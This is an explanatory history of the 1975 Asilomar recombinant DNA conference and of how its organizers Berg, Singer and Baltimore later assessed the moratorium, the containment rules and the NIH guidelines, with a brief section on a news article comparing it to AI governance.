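# How the organizers of the 1975 Asilomar conference later judged it

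## What happened at Asilomar, and which organizers later looked back on it?

The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA took place in Pacific Grove, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Molecular biologists from the United States and twelve other countries met to decide whether they could safely resume certain experiments that join DNA from different species, which they had agreed to pause seven months earlier. They voted to resume, with precautions scaled to the estimated danger. Five scientists organized the meeting and signed its final statement: Paul Berg of Stanford University, David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Sydney Brenner of the Medical Research Council in Cambridge, England, Richard Roblin of Harvard Medical School and Maxine Singer of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. Peterson (2010) notes in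 *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that people have since proposed the meeting as a model for handling other new technologies. Berg, Singer and Baltimore discussed the meeting in print, talks and interviews for more than four decades.

### Recombinant DNA and the SV40 plan

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. They start with restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at particular short sequences. Some of these enzymes, such as EcoRI, leave "sticky" ends. Any two pieces cut by EcoRI have matching ends, so a piece of frog DNA will stick to a piece of bacterial DNA, and a second enzyme, ligase, seals the joint. Researchers usually attach the foreign piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome, and put the plasmid into a bacterium.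 As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign DNA along with its own.

A large part of the worry was that the usual bacterium was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). Most biologists thought the standard laboratory strain, K-12, could no longer live outside the laboratory, but other strains live in the human intestine, and bacteria can pass genes to one another.

Berg met the problem early because his laboratory studied simian virus 40 (SV40), a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. SV40 also inserts its DNA into the chromosomes of the cells it infects. Berg explained in a 2008 *Nature* essay, *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured*, that his group planned to attach three *E. coli* genes to the viral DNA, let the virus carry them into mammalian cells, and see whether they worked there.

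*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes a second project in the laboratory that would do the reverse. The graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* and grow copies of them for study. She described the plan in June 1971 at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was alarmed and telephoned Berg. SV40 could make human cells in culture look like tumor cells, and *E. coli* is a species that lives in the gut. Nobody knew whether the virus caused cancer in people. If it did, bacteria that escaped from the laboratory might carry that danger with them.

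Berg asked other colleagues what they thought and suspended the work before the end of the winter. By then his co-worker David Jackson had joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube, making the first recombinant molecule from two unrelated species, but nobody in the laboratory put it into a living cell. Accounts differ on whether Berg had planned to put his recombinants into bacteria. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he never had. Yi's reconstruction and Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), a history based on archives, interviews and the conference tapes, both contradict this. Mertz's project was to put the recombinants into bacteria.

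In January 1973 Berg brought about 100 scientists to Asilomar for an earlier and less famous meeting, on the hazards of tumor viruses. They found no evidence that any known virus had caused a human cancer. Laboratory practices were more worrying, because for years biologists had sucked viral cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier. Yi writes that when Berg had his staff tested, all of them had antibodies to SV40, a sign of exposure, though none had fallen ill.

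### From the Gordon Conference to the moratorium

The wider alarm began in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal week-long research meeting in New England. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described work he had done with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. They had joined two plasmids, each with a gene for resistance to a different antibiotic, and *E. coli* had copied the hybrid. Stanford applied for a patent on the work in November 1974. After Boyer's talk, two researchers in the audience asked the chairs, Singer and Dieter Söll of Yale, to schedule a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the participants still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government.

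In their letter, Singer and Söll warned of new plasmids and viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". They conceded that nobody had yet established a hazard, and asked the Academy to set up a study committee. *Science* printed the letter that September, and Baltimore reproduced it in full in *Asilomar* (2017), a slide talk.

By October, before the committee had acted, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*, which copied it. Other laboratories began asking for plasmids, and some of them, according to Time's *Doomsday*, planned the kind of tumor-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled.

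The Academy, on Singer's suggestion, put Berg in charge. He met six colleagues at MIT on 17 April 1974, and in a single day they settled on asking other scientists to stop. Singer could not attend and did not sign the result, which became known as the Berg letter. It appeared in *Science* on 26 July with eleven signatures, among them those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In it Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

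- making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have, or that combined resistances not found together in nature;
- joining DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The moratorium therefore covered only some recombinant DNA research, though people often describe it as a halt to all of it. For experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids, the signatories asked only that researchers think hard before starting. They also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

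The request had no legal force, but Baltimore said in 2017 that nobody ever learned of a violation, except in the Soviet Union. Reactions varied. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged to stop his own experiments and argued for tighter restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a public health laboratory in London, wished that the committee had written "less pompously". His complaint was partly understandable, because *Nature* had dropped a word from its version, which made the text seem to ban his long-standing research.

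### Three and a half days in February

Baltimore put the attendance at about 140, and Fredrickson put it at about 150. Berg drew up the final invitation list himself, and most of the guests were scientists working in or close to the field. A few lawyers and government officials also came, along with 16 reporters, who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

The organizers limited the conference to safety and left the alteration of human genes and biological warfare for the future. They later credited the outcome partly to this choice. Baltimore opened the first session by warning that if the people in the room could not agree, there was nobody else they could turn to.

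Three working groups brought draft recommendations. The plasmid group's long, cautious classification of experiments was poorly received. Watson called for an end to the moratorium without such restrictions, and Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months. The animal virus group at first thought that existing precautions for tumor viruses were enough for most experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis of NIH, wanted researchers to wait until they had carriers for the DNA that were safe at least in theory. A day later, the group moved partway toward his position.

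On the second afternoon, Brenner eased the argument by pressing for biological containment as well as physical containment. Until then, the participants had talked mostly about physical containment, which uses barriers such as safety cabinets and air locks to keep modified organisms in the laboratory. For biological containment, researchers would breed bacteria and plasmids so weak that they would die if they escaped. A group of specialists stayed up that night and had a design for a safer carrier by morning.

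On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, an organization of politically active scientists. Its writers denied that molecular biologists could regulate the work wisely on their own and wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants never formally discussed the letter. That evening, the lawyers spoke about negligence and liability, and one suggested that the US secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the rules. Fredrickson thinks this talk did much to unite the scientists.

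The organizers worked through the night on a statement and handed it out on the last morning, with a noon deadline. Brenner forced an early vote on the main point, that "the pause is over" and work should go on with safeguards, and nearly everyone agreed. The details were more contentious, and one participant shouted that the organizers had "prostituted" his working group's text. When Berg finally called for a show of hands on the whole statement, Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen.

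An observer counted about four hands against the provisional text. Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg raised three of them. Two others, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky, later said they had also voted no, which would make five. The opponents were a small minority, but Cohen and Watson had both signed the letter that began the moratorium. The organizers revised the text over the following weeks, and the final version came out in June.

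### Matching the experiment to the laboratory

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), says that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organizers set out four levels of containment, each adding to the precautions of the one before.

| Level | Main laboratory precautions | Bacteria and carriers |
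|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | No eating, drinking or smoking; laboratory coats; prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low risk | No pipetting by mouth; staff-only access; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Existing ones, until safer ones are ready |
| Moderate risk | Gloves; safety cabinets for all transfers; air pressure below that outside | Clearly weakened outside the laboratory |
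| High risk | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste | Rigorously tested, with growth confined to the laboratory |

The organizers reasoned that DNA from warm-blooded vertebrates was more likely than other animal DNA to contain hidden viruses that could make people ill. Copying random fragments of mouse DNA in bacteria therefore required a moderate-risk laboratory and weakened bacteria. The same experiment with frog DNA could be done in a low-risk laboratory with the safest available bacteria and carriers, unless the frog made a known toxin or other dangerous product.

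The organizers wanted some experiments to stay off limits for the time being. These were cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than ten liters of a culture that could make a harmful product. They wrote that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", and they expected to move experiments up or down the scale as knowledge improved.

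The new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH issued its full guidelines in 1976. They graded physical containment from P1 (standard practice) to P4 (air locks and showers) and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant the ordinary K-12 strain. EK2 required a K-12 strain so weakened that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 also required checking the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

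Legislators proposed laws on the subject in the 1970s, but according to the National Library of Medicine none passed. NIH relied on scientists' sense of obligation and on its power to withhold grants. Because the guidelines were not law, NIH could amend them as experience accumulated, though it did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978.

### The retrospectives

Berg died in 2023, as Lukiw (2023), in *A tribute to Dr. Paul Berg*, records, Singer in 2024 and Baltimore in 2025, so their testimony is complete. Its main items are these:

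- **1995:** Berg and Singer, an article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*
- **2000:** a meeting for the conference's twenty-fifth anniversary
- **2004:** Berg, an article for the Nobel Prize website
- **2008:** Berg, the essay in *Nature*
- **2009:** Baltimore, interviews with Sara Lippincott for the *David Baltimore Oral History Interview*
- **2017:** Baltimore, the talk *Asilomar*, on 18 July
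- **2022:** Baltimore, interviews with David Zierler of the Caltech Heritage Project, begun in December 2021

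## What does Paul Berg's 2008 essay in Nature argue?

Berg wrote his two-page 2008 essay for a *Nature* series called "Meetings that changed the world". He argued that the 1975 conference had succeeded, because research went on under strict rules and 33 years later he knew of no harm to public health. He also argued that a similar conference on the disputes of 2008, such as that over embryonic stem cells, would probably fail, because some of the conditions that had helped in 1975 no longer held.

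### Who raised the alarm

Berg begins by saying that scientists were the first to warn of the danger, not the politicians, religious groups or journalists readers might expect. As an example, he writes that his own laboratory put off its SV40 experiments "until we could be sure that the risk was nonexistent".

Berg told the story less smoothly in an interview with Discover, a popular science magazine, when he was 78 (in 2004 or 2005). When Pollack telephoned to object, Berg was annoyed and told him to go to hell. He decided only later that he could not know whether the experiment was "100 percent safe". He also said that his group had aimed to put new genes into bacterial cells as well as human ones. On that disputed point, he agrees with Yi and Fredrickson rather than the National Library of Medicine.

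The participants at Asilomar did not require one another to eliminate all risk, which no laboratory can do. On the second day Brenner asked whether anyone believed that they could do the work, even with bacterial genes alone, "with absolutely no hazard". They then had to decide how much risk to accept, and in which experiments.

### How the participants came to agree

Berg observed that scientists at the meeting acknowledged the risks of other people's experiments but not of their own. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* (2023), a news article that summarizes the essay and applies it to AI, reports this and the steps that followed. Fredrickson suggests that one reason was that the participants came from separate specialties, such as tumor viruses and plasmids, and each group suspected that strangers would restrict its field.

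The suspicion had some basis. On the third afternoon, a working group led by Donald Brown of the Carnegie Institution reported on DNA from animals and other complex organisms. It put all "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers copy random fragments of an organism's DNA, in its highest hazard class. This dismayed the researchers who would have had to move their work into scarce high-containment laboratories.

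Berg then recalls, in Quartz's summary, one scientist warning the others that if they did nothing, they could expect a public backlash, government interference or legislation. The lawyers made much the same point. One of them, Alexander Capron, told the public radio station Michigan Public (2025) that they had warned the scientists to take the lead. Otherwise "there would be others who would step in", who would know less and care less about the scientists' enthusiasm for the field. Fredrickson gives the lawyers much of the credit for uniting the room, whereas Berg attributes the warning to a scientist, though both could be right.

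Fear of legislation could also be a reason to oppose rules. Lederberg, who later voted against the statement, objected to the plasmid group's detailed rules because he saw a danger of their "crystallizing into legislation". So the fear gave participants a reason to agree on something, but they still had to find rules most of them could accept.

In Berg's account, experts estimated the risk of each type of experiment and set the precautions to match. If the participants had voted yes or no on the whole field, people who copied harmless bacterial genes would have had to wait alongside people who worked with tumor viruses. Berg told Discover that putting *E. coli* genes back into *E. coli* was an experiment "you can do in your kitchen sink", but that putting toxin genes into a bacterium that lives in people did not sound "like a great idea".

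Grading also left room for negotiation. In their final statement, the organizers were less strict about shotgun experiments than Brown's group had been, for example in how they treated mouse and frog DNA.

The estimates were weak. Berg and Singer (1995) conceded in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that the participants had few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgment. Grading let scientists act together before the data existed, as long as they were willing to change the grades later.

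Berg also valued the presence of the press. He thought that public debate, which many scientists had feared, encouraged responsible discussion. He wrote that journalists made up about 15 percent of the participants, which looks high, since by Fredrickson's figures the share was closer to 10 percent.

The public debate was also rougher than the word "responsible" suggests. Berg told Discover that the public at first applauded the scientists, but within months people were comparing them to a "fox guarding the chicken coop". He still thought the conference had gained the public's trust. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations, in which opponents sued to stop the research and legislators drafted bills of the kind the scientists had acted partly to prevent. Congress passed none of the bills.

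### "Remarkably effective"

Berg wrote that the 1976 NIH guidelines "have proved remarkably effective", and his main evidence was the safety record. The blog post *Asilomar '75* (2008) quotes the passage. He said that researchers around the world had carried out "countless experiments with recombinant DNA without reported incident", and that as far as he knew none had been a hazard to public health. He added that scientists had largely stopped worrying about moving DNA between species because they had found that such exchanges occur in nature.

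Berg had made this claim before, and the number of experiments he cited had grown over time. In 1995 he and Singer wrote of "literally millions" in 20 years. In his longer 2004 article for the Nobel Prize website, he wrote of hundreds of millions. At about the same time, he told Discover that there had been "billions". The 2008 essay called them "countless".

The total must have risen steeply, since good high schools were already teaching such experiments by 1995. But Berg and Singer gave no source for their figure. Statements made only months apart differed between hundreds of millions and billions, which suggests that Berg was not working from a count, so the numbers are best read as "a great many".

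His wording about harm became more careful over the same period. In 1995 he wrote that the experiments had gone "without incident". In 2008 he wrote that they had gone without *reported* incident and, "as far as we know", without danger to the public. The later claim is easier to defend because it would still be true if a laboratory worker had caught a mild infection from a modified bacterium and nobody had traced it.

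However, a clean record does not show that the rules worked, because the record would also be clean if the experiments had never been dangerous. Berg and Singer came close to saying this. Some scientists had argued in the 1970s that recombinant organisms posed no risk, and Berg and Singer wrote that by 1995 the "overwhelming assessment" was that those scientists had been right. If so, there was no epidemic for the guidelines to prevent. *Asilomar '75* interprets the essay this way, as support for Watson, who had opposed the rules in 1975.

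Fredrickson argued in 1991 that people should judge the conference only by what the participants could have known in 1975, which would exclude both the absence of accidents and the later benefits of the research. This is stricter than it needs to be, since the record does show that resuming the work did not cause anything terrible, though it cannot show that the participants needed showers and air locks.

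Other outcomes better support Berg's word "effective". Research resumed, and NIH relaxed the restrictions as evidence came in. Laboratory habits also improved; some biologists had been sucking up viral cultures by mouth. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Grace (2015) reports that Berg considered the push for physical safety precautions one of the meeting's most important results. She points out that these precautions were useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous.

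### A line that Berg probably did not write

The summary above the essay contains its best-known line, that the rules agreed in California let scientists "push research to its limits" while keeping the public safe. Nature's editors almost certainly wrote that line. The next sentence introduces "Organizer Paul Berg" in the third person and announces the question he will ask, which is how a magazine's editors normally introduce a contributor.

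Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha nevertheless attribute the line to Berg in *CRISPR Democracy*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology about a newer method of editing genes. They take it to imply that geneticists have a right to push research to its limits, and that only technically defined risks justify restraint. Berg himself opens more modestly, writing that the participants agreed that research "should continue but under stringent guidelines".

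The mistake most weakens the critics' claim that Berg asserted a right to push research as far as it would go. He did not, at least not in those words. But he did judge the meeting mainly by whether anyone was harmed, and their complaint that this test is too narrow does not depend on who wrote the summary.

### Could such a meeting settle other disputes?

Berg then asks whether an "Asilomar-type conference" could help to resolve several controversies of his own day:

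- the use of fetal tissue in research;
- research on embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body;
- gene therapy, both the kind that changes only the patient's body cells and the kind that passes to the patient's children;
- the genetic modification of food crops.

InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes Berg as saying that a conference seeking consensus among contentious views would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation".

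Berg explained the problem with values most fully in his interview with Discover. To obtain embryonic stem cells, researchers usually destroy an embryo a few days old. Some people believe that the embryo is a person and that destroying it is murder. Berg said "you can't" hold a meeting with people who arrive with that belief.

In 1975 Watson and Andrew Lewis disagreed sharply about how dangerous recombinant DNA was, but both wanted to prevent an epidemic, and further experiments could show who was closer to the truth. Experiments cannot settle a dispute over whether an embryo is a person, and better containment would not satisfy anyone who thinks it is. Berg complained that people facing a contentious issue always ask for another Asilomar, as though it were "a magic mechanism for resolving problems".

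Berg took a side in the stem-cell dispute. He told Discover that he had felt "a strong sense of injustice" about bills in Congress to ban cloning for stem-cell research, particularly a provision that would have denied Americans any therapy developed with the technique. His description of the disagreement still seems fair, because people on either side could accept it.

Berg's argument is convincing for stem cells but probably too sweeping for crops. Disputes about embryos are about values, but disputes about crops are partly about safety, and people could in principle grade the risks of crops as they did those of bacteria. A reader who commented on the post *Asilomar '75* suggested doing so, because genes inserted into a crop can spread to related wild plants. The post's author disagreed because he thought that the dangers were exaggerated and that people with ideological interests would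 take over any such conference.

Berg also had doubts because of who employs the scientists. He writes that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked at public institutions, so they could get together and voice their opinions. He must have been using "public" loosely, since Stanford, MIT and Harvard are private universities, though their biologists relied heavily on government grants.

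The participant list in Fredrickson's history supports the general point. Of about 150 scientists, only six are listed under a company or a company's research institute, such as Merck, General Electric or the drug maker Searle. One of the six, Aaron Shatkin of the Roche Institute, led the working group on animal viruses.

Scientists' employment affects what a pause in research puts at risk, and for whom. A university biologist who described an unfinished experiment to rivals, or agreed to wait seven months, risked losing credit for a discovery. A company scientist who did so might give away a trade secret or delay a product, and might need an employer's permission to speak at all.

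Berg added that economic self-interest now "beset" many issues in science and technology. In 1995 he and Singer had already warned that closer ties between universities and industry could strain the openness and trust that basic research depends on.

The contrast with 1975 was real, but Berg slightly overstated it. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method three months before the conference. The participants also had careers to protect, which may help explain why they saw hazards mostly in other people's laboratories. But there was not yet an industry. Berg and Singer wrote that commercial products took longer to arrive than scientists had predicted, and that their number grew steadily only from the mid-1980s.

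Commercial interest is a greater obstacle to repeating Asilomar than disputes over values. Organizers could avoid those disputes by limiting a meeting to safety, as Berg and his colleagues did. That would not help if commercial interest kept the people who best understood the risks from speaking freely or stopping their work.

### What Quartz added about AI

Berg was writing about biology. Quartz added the comparison with AI in its article, which moves between his points and its own inferences so quickly that a reader could confuse them. The article appeared after more than 10,000 people had signed a March 2023 letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited 23 principles for beneficial AI that computer scientists had drawn up at a conference at Asilomar in 2017.

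Quartz likens the Berg committee to Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. It argues that the 2017 principles are not enough, and that AI needs an industrywide agreement on which research is hazardous and how to limit it. It also presents biotechnology as a safe and prosperous model, based in part on a Google search that found no headlines raising concerns about splicing DNA. That search is a poor test, since *CRISPR Democracy* describes boycotts, destroyed research plots and a World Trade Organization case over modified crops.

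Berg's conditions pose a larger difficulty. After reporting his point about public institutions, Quartz notes that most AI scientists work for private companies, that a handful of these companies dominate the field, and that OpenAI had withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety. If Berg was right about why scientists could agree in 1975, AI companies would probably find it much harder to reach the agreement that Quartz recommends.

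## What did Singer and Baltimore conclude, and where did they differ from Berg?

Singer and Baltimore agreed with Berg that scientists had been right to pause and then resume under rules. They differed from him, and sometimes from each other, about how good the rules were, whether there should have been a law, and what to do about disputes that scientists cannot settle by experiment.

### Caution about a danger that never appeared

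In their 1995 article for the conference's twentieth anniversary, Berg and Singer conceded that the organisms had posed no risk, but they still thought that scientists had gained from being cautious. Later opinion about the risk has been similar. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, a 2025 article addressed to microbiologists, describes the fears of the time as "greatly overstated".

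Berg and Singer saw the gain as political. They argued that because scientists had been open about what they did not know, officials adopted guidelines that began strict but could be loosened as people learned more about the modified organisms. Congress passed no restrictive law. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and the president and several members of Congress had tried one themselves.

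This is a better defense than the safety record because it would hold even if the organisms had always been harmless. But it depends on a guess about what Congress would have done if the scientists had kept quiet. Berg and Singer gave no evidence for that guess, and one could argue that the moratorium itself alarmed people and brought the legislators in.

Yanow (1979), in *Interview with Dr. Maxine F. Singer*, asked Singer whether she regretted the moratorium. She replied that it was probably "the only thing to do", but it had consequences the scientists had not understood, and she regretted many of them. Watson had apologized publicly for his part, and she believed that Cohen also thought the moratorium was a mistake. Berg, Baltimore and Norton Zinder, another signatory of the Berg letter, more or less agreed with her.

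Berg was much less cheerful during the controversy than he was in 2008. According to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, he wrote to a senator in 1977 that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". He hardly had time for research.

Baltimore was the most critical of the rules themselves. In his 2017 keynote at an NIH workshop, he said that the guidelines had been "overly strict" and that no danger had ever materialized. Berg had called the same guidelines "remarkably effective". Both can be true, since an overly strict rule may still keep people safe, but Baltimore criticized the excess strictness, which Berg did not mention. Baltimore did not claim that anyone could have known better in 1975. He had told Lippincott in 2009 that nobody had any real experience of what these molecules could do, so "anybody's imagination was as good as everybody else's".

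### Rules that could change

Berg and Singer thought that regulators could use the same approach for other hazards. They said governments commonly fail in two ways, by regulating a material only after it has done dramatic harm and by keeping strict rules in place after learning that the risk is minimal. Berg and Singer wanted regulators to issue guidelines while the risk was still uncertain and to revise them promptly as evidence came in.

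The agencies that regulate food, drugs and crops had set special criteria for products made with recombinant DNA, and by 1995 they had dropped only some of them. Breeders who crossed plants traditionally, probably introducing unknown genetic changes, faced looser requirements than those who inserted a single known gene. Berg and Singer called this "scientifically indefensible" and blamed widespread scientific illiteracy. But the example is awkward for them, since it also suggests that regulators do not relax their rules just because the evidence has improved.

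In 1979 Singer had pointed to a more mundane obstacle. The first NIH guidelines, she told Yanow, contained no procedure for making changes, so NIH could amend them only by rewriting the whole document. The revised guidelines, in use from January 1979, set out three procedures:

- for minor changes, the NIH director could decide on the advice of the agency's recombinant DNA office;
- for intermediate changes, NIH had to publish the proposal and the advisory committee had to discuss it before the director decided;
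- for substantial changes, the public also had at least 30 days to comment.

So some of the flexibility that Berg and Singer praised in 1995 had to be added later. The organizers had always expected to move experiments up or down the scale, but the first guidelines included no convenient way to do it. Anyone who copies the idea would do well to include an amendment procedure in the first version.

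The revision also let biosafety committees at universities and other institutions approve experiments without asking NIH first. Scientists had resisted this in 1975 and 1976 because they did not want colleagues judging their proposals. Singer said that after three years under the first guidelines, they had decided that their colleagues, "bad as they may be", were preferable to the federal government.

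### Would a law have been worse?

Baltimore said in 2017 that the guidelines could be relaxed gradually because they "were not law and were judged by scientists". The first reason is plausible, since only Congress could have changed a statute, and legislators gain little by voting to loosen a safety rule.

Singer, however, had not opposed a law in principle. She told Yanow that scientists would have backed "a reasonable bill" and that Congress alone was to blame for not passing one. The main dispute was whether federal rules should override state and local ones. Senator Edward Kennedy insisted that states and towns be free to make their own. Singer thought researchers would then move to escape the strictest towns, and the National Library of Medicine notes that she argued for national standards throughout the controversy. She also objected to proposed fines of $10,000 a day for even minor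 infringements. In her view, environmental groups would not compromise either, and no law passed.

That left private companies free to ignore the guidelines. Yanow had heard from a Senate office that Genentech, a young biotechnology company in California, was doing so. Singer did not think its experiments were dangerous, because as far as she knew they all used the weak K-12 strain of *E. coli*. She still thought it "probably too bad" that nothing controlled private work, though she preferred having no controls to the proposed laws.

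In 1995 Singer and Berg listed the avoidance of "restrictive national legislation" among the successes and did not mention the gap in private regulation. The word "restrictive" keeps the two statements consistent, but the emphasis had changed. People who cite Asilomar as evidence that voluntary rules are enough will find more support in Baltimore's talk than in Singer's interview.

In Britain, Singer said, every proposed experiment went to a central government committee, and by 1979 the British had made less progress than the Americans in revising their rules. She blamed smallpox for the delay, rather than the form of the rules. A woman in Birmingham had died of smallpox in 1978, in an outbreak that investigators traced to a laboratory. The outbreak revealed nothing new about recombinant DNA, but at a meeting in England in April 1979, Singer found that nobody could discuss recombinant DNA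 without smallpox coming up.

The second half of Baltimore's explanation, that scientists were the judges, is only partly right. The NIH advisory committee began with 11 or 12 members, two of whom represented the public. By mid-1979 it had 25 members. The office of the secretary of health, education and welfare had taken over the appointments and added many more laypeople. Singer described the result as "terribly polarized". The secretary's office had at first rejected Baltimore because it regarded him as a "proponent" of the research. Singer worried that the committee would hold up science, but conceded that it had not yet done so. NIH continued to relax the guidelines in the following years, with the laypeople still on the committee.

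### Laypeople and reporters

Singer wanted officials and scientists to work in the open, publish their proposals and take public comments seriously, as NIH had done with its early drafts. She did not think this required laypeople to take part in every technical decision. Scientists on the committee had to explain everything in ordinary language, which took a long time and lost precision, and she thought many lay members had not realized how much they would need to learn.

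Singer also had a bad experience in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where she testified in June 1976 when the city council was considering Harvard's plan for a recombinant DNA laboratory. People were rude to her in ways she had never experienced. She believed some local scientists had stirred up the dispute to serve other causes, such as unionizing laboratory workers.

Baltimore gave Lippincott a more positive account of the same city. The council appointed a committee of ordinary citizens, including a nurse and a man who delivered oil, to advise on whether the NIH guidelines were safe enough. He said they "did a magnificent job", listening to everybody, working out "who the kooks were", and endorsing the guidelines with a little more local control.

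Singer and Baltimore were mostly describing different stages, first the hearings and then the review. Still, the Cambridge committee is evidence against Singer's doubts about lay judgment, though its task was easier than the NIH committee's. It had to decide only whether a set of rules was adequate, not classify experiments month after month. The episode also supports her fear of local politics. Tom Maniatis, the biologist who wanted to begin the work at Harvard, left for Cold Spring Harbor and then the California Institute of Technology, and returned only after the controversy had calmed down.

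They disagreed more plainly about the press. In 1979 Singer said that the media, with help from some scientists, had done "a magnificent job in making something out of nothing". Her view had softened by 1995, when she and Berg wrote that much of the reporting on genetics was good, but that reporters still tended to exaggerate findings.

Baltimore was consistently more positive about the press coverage. In 2009 he said that the first stories after the conference had "a scare aspect" but were responsible. "Well, we were scared!" he added. He thought the press embargo had helped because reporters could begin with the result, though he misremembered that result as a call to continue the moratorium, when the participants had voted to end it. In 2017 he called the coverage a "huge benefit" that had begun to educate the public about biology and had made "DNA" a crossword answer.

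Singer, too, came to value the intense public education that followed Asilomar. The National Library of Medicine's *The Science Administrator as Advocate* quotes her warning in 2000 about scientists' "withdrawal" from it. She partly blamed scientists for consumers' resistance to genetically modified crops, though she suspected that much of it came from dislike of large agricultural companies.

### Leaving ethics off the agenda

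Critics had often complained that the organizers ignored the ethics of genetic engineering. Berg and Singer replied in 1995 that the choice "was deliberate". They said that time at Asilomar was too short, that discussing speculative applications that were not imminent had seemed premature, and that the possible danger to public health was more urgent.

They were aware of the ethical questions. Yi writes that around the time of the 1973 meeting on tumor viruses, Berg was corresponding with the bioethicist Leon Kass about the social consequences of genetics. He also invited Roblin to that meeting because Roblin had co-written an article on the possibility of gene therapy.

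In 1995 Berg and Singer defended the narrow agenda, but they did not claim that it had made agreement possible. Lewis (2009), a commentator and not an organizer, made that stronger claim. He argued that science could in principle determine which containment would reduce the risk, and that a wider meeting would never have reached that question. But he also wondered whether a parallel series of discussions with more people and topics might have spared scientists some of the later controversy.

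Lewis's suggestion exposes a weakness in the organizers' defense. A shortage of time explains why they left ethics out of a three-and-a-half-day meeting, but not why nobody held a second one. Their other reason, that the discussion was premature, is also questionable. Berg and Singer themselves wrote that very few people at Asilomar had foreseen how far the technology would reach. If scientists are that bad at predicting applications, they may not know when the right time to discuss the ethics has come.

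By 1995 many of the questions had come up, and Berg and Singer wanted "vigorous, informed public debate" about them. They thought people would need protection from employers and insurers who might use genetic tests against them. They were less patient with the religious leaders who wanted to ban patents on human genes, and remarked that scientists who make genes from chemicals "do not think of human DNA molecules as holy". They reported that many scientists would not consider changing the genes that people pass to their children without proof of benefit and complete assurance of safety. This test is strict but technical, and would not satisfy someone who thinks such changes are wrong in themselves.

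Singer had been confident that scientists could be trusted on such matters. In *Maxine Singer*, a television interview from the late 1980s, Moyers asked how she could be sure that nobody would try to make human hybrids. She answered that scientists "share the same values" as everyone else and had been the most resistant to genetically engineering human beings.

Baltimore put less weight on scientists' values. In 2017 he defined the "Asilomar Process" as experts deciding how to move forward with a new capability. He thought it was not right for debates about embryos and gene alteration, because those questions are "religious, ethical and moral" and do not belong to scientists alone. He said the public had to be more involved, "even though that is hard to arrange".

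Berg and Baltimore started from much the same point, but Berg had expected a conference on such disputes to fail, whereas Baltimore wanted to change who attended. Baltimore called a December 2015 meeting on gene editing, which had relatively fewer scientists and more representatives of the public, "a start". He does not explain in his slides how such a group would reach a decision, and Berg's objection about embryos still applies. But a broader meeting could be useful even if it ended in disagreement, for instance by informing legislators who have to decide anyway.

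### Conditions that Berg did not stress

When Yanow asked Singer in 1979 whether she would do the same again, Singer found the question "very hard to answer". She said the moratorium had made sense because recombinant DNA was so easy to take up. Most molecular biology laboratories already had what they needed, so a researcher could decide to use the technique one day and begin the next. If each experiment had taken a year, or five years as some do in physics, there would have been plenty of time to talk without stopping anyone. On this view, a pause is worthwhile only when a technique is about to spread faster than people can discuss it.

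Baltimore also named foreign participation as a condition. He said in 2017 that the international attendance "was key" because no organization can make countries follow guidelines. The organizers had brought in Brenner to make their committee international. Baltimore did not discuss Berg's worry about commercial interests, and mentioned new industries only as one of the technology's benefits.

The table sets out the three positions, with dates where a view changed.

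| | Verdict | Conditions named | Could it work again? |
|---|---|---|---|
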